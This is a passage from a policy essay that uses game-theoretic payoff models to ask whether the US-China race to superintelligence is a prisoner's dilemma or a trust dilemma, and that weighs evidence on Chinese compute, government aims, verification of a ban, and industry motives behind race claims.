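If racing is this dangerous, both states would prefer that neither raced, and each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to ASI is a trust dilemma.

The paper's payoff table illustrating this contains a slip. It gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, the table gives 2 to a state that holds back while the other races, and 0 to the racer. Holding back is then better whatever the other side does, so there is no dilemma. Swapping the 2 and the 0 produces the game the paper's text describes. In that game, if *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

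This threshold is very low, and Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But the threshold is low partly because holding back alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race in the corrected table. If holding back alone had a payoff of −10 instead of 0, a state would need to be 58% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom, it would need to be 80% sure. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a mutual race would itself threaten the survival of both states, so being left behind could not be much worse. That is plausible if the danger of war or loss of control is high, but much less so if it is a few per cent.

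### When a mistake about the rival changes the answer

Another of their examples shows where an error like the one about Germany would matter. In it, the United States is about to develop ASI and believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds ASI.

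Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that a state concerned with its own survival may risk everyone else's. They contrast this with Arthur Compton's response to the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

But suppose the technology is the same and the true chance that China builds it is 5%. The United States has then accepted a 10% risk of catastrophe to avoid a 5% risk, and it should have held back.

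A better estimate of the rival can change whether a side builds in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side builds regardless of what it learns about the other. The news about Germany was enough to make Rotblat leave Los Alamos, but it gave Groves, who already had the Soviet Union in mind, no reason to stop.

In a trust dilemma, a false belief that a rival is racing can also become self-fulfilling. If the United States wrongly concludes that China is sprinting and starts its own sprint, China then has a good reason to start one too. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could have this effect.

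### What the payoffs leave open

All these payoffs are invented, as Grace says of her own, and she points out that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post that credits Grace, gives a more general rule. If *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more.

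This formula does not include the harm of losing the race. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore cannot turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean that restraint requires more trust.

In a paper for RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a less hopeful result. In their basic model, two countries each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. When the perceived benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying, both are likely to hurry, even if both would be better off slowing down together. When the risks seem greater than the benefits, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

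In the model, exactly one country develops AGI, whatever the two choose. Neither can choose a future without AGI, the option that makes restraint attractive in Grace's game. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether stopping is possible.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do allow both states to pause. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and ask how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing pays. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. For two evenly matched states with little uncertainty about whether ASI can be built, their formulas give these results:

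- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- If it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma.
- If it costs more than about 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would win.

The situation is worse when one state is ahead. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which the leader prefers to pause because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. Under those conditions, the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake, so a pause by the leader alone would not end the race.

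A disagreement about the danger can do as much harm as a difference in strength. Suppose that in Grace's game one government puts the chance of doom at 10% and the other puts it at 60%. The confident government is in a prisoner's dilemma and builds. The worried one would prefer that neither built, but once the other is building, it does better by building too. The game is therefore a trust dilemma only if both governments see it as one. Katzke and Futerman get this agreement by assuming that both are rational and well informed.

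Rivals might keep racing even if they all fear losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind.

### Whether a ban could be verified

If the game is a trust dilemma, each state needs a way to check that the other is not racing. Katzke and Futerman do not think promises would be enough, because no penalty for breaking one could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

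Arms control agreements are rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets, according to an argument Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that both are true of AI in general, and expect attempts to control all of it to fail.

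They are more optimistic about a ban limited to ASI projects. Such a project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see without inspectors entering the country, and nobody depends on ASI yet because it does not exist. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, proposes combining several checks. Intelligence agencies would watch energy use and construction, outside auditors would examine how data centres use their compute, and mechanisms built into chips would help enforce the rules.

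This optimism depends on ASI continuing to require the largest data centres. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute required. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve that much in the long run, and think developers will probably be able to build ASI on widely available hardware.

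That would also weaken the argument about war. Large, visible sites make a project easy to verify, but they also give a rival obvious targets to bomb. If ASI no longer required such sites, a state could hide its project more easily, and both the danger of a preventive strike and the chances of an effective ban might fall.

It may also be hard to say which projects a ban covers. Companies are pursuing AGI while selling AI systems for everyday use, and useful commercial models may develop into superintelligent ones without a clear break. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and still disagree about whether its next model was a product or a forbidden weapon. A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but it would also restrict commercial AI and need tightening as algorithms improved.

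Joint research on safety avoids some of these problems. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if attempts at restriction fail, because it would improve the chances that whoever deployed ASI first knew how to control it.

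## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whose assumptions Katzke and Futerman used to argue against racing, wrote the best-known argument that the race with China is real. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China "isn't at all out of the game yet", and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of such claims, he expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI and wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China.

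Dario Amodei of Anthropic described an "entente strategy" the same year, crediting it to a RAND draft. Under this strategy, a group of allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping the best chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a stronger military equipped with AI.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first.

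The overall case is that superintelligence may give its builder a decisive advantage, that China is close behind, and that a one-party state could mobilise quickly once it decided to. These claims need different evidence. China may be able to compete at the frontier even if its government does not want AGI or ASI as a decisive weapon, and that government may later change its mind.

Amodei still accepts the race premise but no longer concludes from it that the United States should hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It proposes working with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips, on the view that holding China back makes it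 safe for America to slow down.

The commission has also widened its concerns. In its 2025 report, it urged a large programme in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The technology chapters of the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI production, from chips to models.

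### How close China is

China's released models are close to the best available. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag on cyber, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, earlier estimates of the overall gap reached 12 to 14 months. None of these figures covers unreleased models.

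China is much further behind in compute. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the commission, compares the largest known training runs of 2025 and reports that xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

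Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects that in 2027 the United States will have about six times as much compute as Chinese firms can use, including compute they rent abroad. Strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rental, along with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would raise the ratio to twelve. By 2030 it could be anywhere from three to seventeen, depending on American policy and on how many chips China can make.

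Chinese laboratories have stayed close with so little compute partly through efficient designs, such as models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each word. They may also have copied American models through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Graylin thinks this is exaggerated, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and American companies also distil and build on one another's models. To the extent that the committee is right, China is less able to win than the three-month gap suggests, because distillation can keep a follower close but can't by itself produce a model better than any that exists. It also means that when American laboratories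 speed up, they speed up their Chinese rivals too.

Spending is similarly unbalanced. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which would be about $125 billion in today's American economy. The four companies planned to spend up to about six times that. Not all of the money is for AI, and they will spend some of it abroad, but if even a fifth went on AI inside the United States, that would exceed the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

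For China, Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that puts 2025 spending by the main cloud providers at less than $40 billion, and a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for the whole country. The same 0.4% of Chinese GDP would be a little under $80 billion, between the two estimates. Spending on this scale is poor evidence of a state sprint in either country, because companies also build data centres to sell ordinary services.

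How much a few months' lead matters depends on what the leader would gain from it. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help. If this gives the leader a rapidly growing advantage, a rival three months behind might never catch up, but if the effects come gradually, the rival has time to do so. Graylin expects gradual effects and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks Amodei how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination, and why industry, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Nobody has yet given a detailed answer that could be checked, but the possibility of such domination is serious enough that a rival's aims matter.

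Americans are most likely to be wrong about China's aims. In 1942 the Allies could not examine German laboratories or German intentions. Today anyone can download a leading Chinese model and test it, and outside researchers can estimate the size of a Chinese data centre. A large mistake about China's capability would therefore be hard to sustain, but nobody can tell from a model's published weights what the Chinese government wants it for.

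### What the Chinese government wants

The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. According to Transformer, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent purpose is to help a slowing economy and an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that is a weak commitment for a document that sets national priorities.

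This line is harder to interpret in translation because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Luong explains that Chinese documents use it for broadly capable systems, without equating them to human intelligence, and that policy emphasizes goals such as manufacturing productivity. An American who reads "AGI" in a translated plan may therefore see an ambition not stated in the original. The term doesn't rule out that ambition, though, since a broadly capable system could turn out to match humans in every domain.

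Analysts who follow Chinese policy mostly agree that it favors widespread use of AI over a race to superintelligence. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution testified to a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology. An article by China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Luong's paper describes a Chinese theory that leadership comes from widespread use and steady improvement instead of a single breakthrough model. This finding is awkward for the commission that published the paper, because in 2024 it asked Congress to fund a race to such a breakthrough.

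Published plans are limited evidence, because a government that wanted a decisive weapon would have good reason to leave it out of them, as the US did with the Manhattan Project. The Chinese government's handling of chips is more informative. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would require. When the US government allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval to buy them. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that, judging by remarks from the US commerce secretary, none had been sold. A government that expected the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the world within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could get. China's government chose to protect its own chip industry, which makes more sense if it expects a long contest.

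Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. They have less money, though. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

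These company goals weaken the argument that China isn't racing. The American effort is also mostly commercial, so a Chinese laboratory could reach AGI without a state project. But the companies' goals do not show that the state regards AGI as a weapon. Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as commercial rivals competing for survival, and says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before its breakthrough in January 2025.

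The best evidence for a more determined state effort concerns chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret, state-backed programme in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is needed to make the most advanced chips, but had not yet produced working chips with it. People familiar with the programme compared it to the Manhattan Project. The programme shows that China can organise a secret crash effort around a technology it considers vital, and success would remove the main limit on its AI. But advanced chips also go into phones, cars and ordinary weapons, so a government with no interest in superintelligence would still want the machine.

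The House Homeland Security Committee says China's release of open models is a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on them. Graylin disputes this and attributes the releases to commercial motives, such as Alibaba's wish to sell cloud services. Even if the committee is right, spreading cheap models around the world is an odd way to pursue a monopoly on superintelligence. The committee's report also has an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army. Military use is a real concern, but armies can use AI for hacking or planning without expecting it to defeat every rival at once.

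### Whether China could change course quickly

Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not currently sprinting to superintelligence, but it is a much weaker guide to 2027 or 2028. Graylin, who is sceptical of the race premise, accepts that the Chinese state can direct its companies when it sees critical national interests at stake. The state has already pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

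The sixfold American advantage in compute is less reassuring because several competing companies share it. If five of them had equal shares, a Chinese project that pooled all the compute available to Chinese firms would have more than 80% as much as any one of them, or about 40% under the stricter controls. In practice it would have less, because the chips are of different makes and in different places, some of them in foreign data centres that Beijing does not control. Taking them over would also shut down the services that the AI+ Initiative is meant to spread. A sprint would therefore be possible but very disruptive, which would make it hard to hide.

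Germany kept to its 1942 decision until the end of the war, but by then it had little industry to spare. China has a great deal, and it adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. But it lacks chips, and a change of policy can't produce those quickly.

Belfield's signs of a rival sprint suggest watching for companies handing over compute to a central project and for leading researchers or laboratories going quiet. China made one ambiguous move in October 2026. Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) that Chinese ministries had proposed restricting exports of AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The proposal would also ban exports of the core technology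 of large models trained on sensitive national data.

If the rules stopped Chinese laboratories from publishing their best models, outsiders would lose much of their evidence about Chinese capability, and the situation would be more like that of 1942. The rules alone would not be a sign that China is racing to superintelligence, since the United States also restricts exports of AI technology, and the Chinese commerce ministry's reasons included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

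### Who gains from race claims

According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". China did publish a national AI plan that year that aimed to lead the world by 2030, but this does not amount to a crash programme for AGI. Nine years after Altman's warning, Transformer found no concerted effort in China to centralise compute.

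Other companies have used the same argument against regulation and for more government spending. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion.

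Anthropic and Nvidia draw different policies from the premise, and each company's policy suits its business. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, and argues in its paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and keep their advantage in compute by not making it easier for China to catch up. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology.

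A self-interested claim can still be true. During the missile gap, the Army and Navy had budgetary reasons to doubt the Air Force's numbers, and they were much closer to the truth. The sceptics about China also have commitments. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, its editor and others who have argued against the race narrative. Motive affects how much weight a claim deserves when no evidence accompanies it. If a company would warn of a Chinese AGI project whether or not one existed, officials learn almost nothing from its warning and need to examine the chips, budgets and documents directly.

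Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the paper, calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He argues that this story, rather than talk of competition in general, misrepresents China and could become self-fulfilling, as race claims can in a trust dilemma. Transformer reports a small example of the damage such talk can do. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

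"Fiction" is a fair word for the claim that China is known to be running a state project to win superintelligence, but it is too strong for the claim that China might start one, or that a Chinese company might reach AGI without one. The danger Ó hÉigeartaigh describes also depends more on American behaviour than on American statements, because Beijing can see about $740 billion of capital spending as easily as it can read a policy document.

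### Talks between the two governments

The two governments have begun to discuss AI while continuing to compete over it. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If officials adopt this term, their use of it will no longer be a useful sign that a government is pursuing ASI.

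Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the meeting.

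Xi's words are consistent with a sincere fear of losing control of AI. They are also what a country with less compute would want its rival to hear, since it gains if that rival slows down. A channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it would not let either government check what the other is training.
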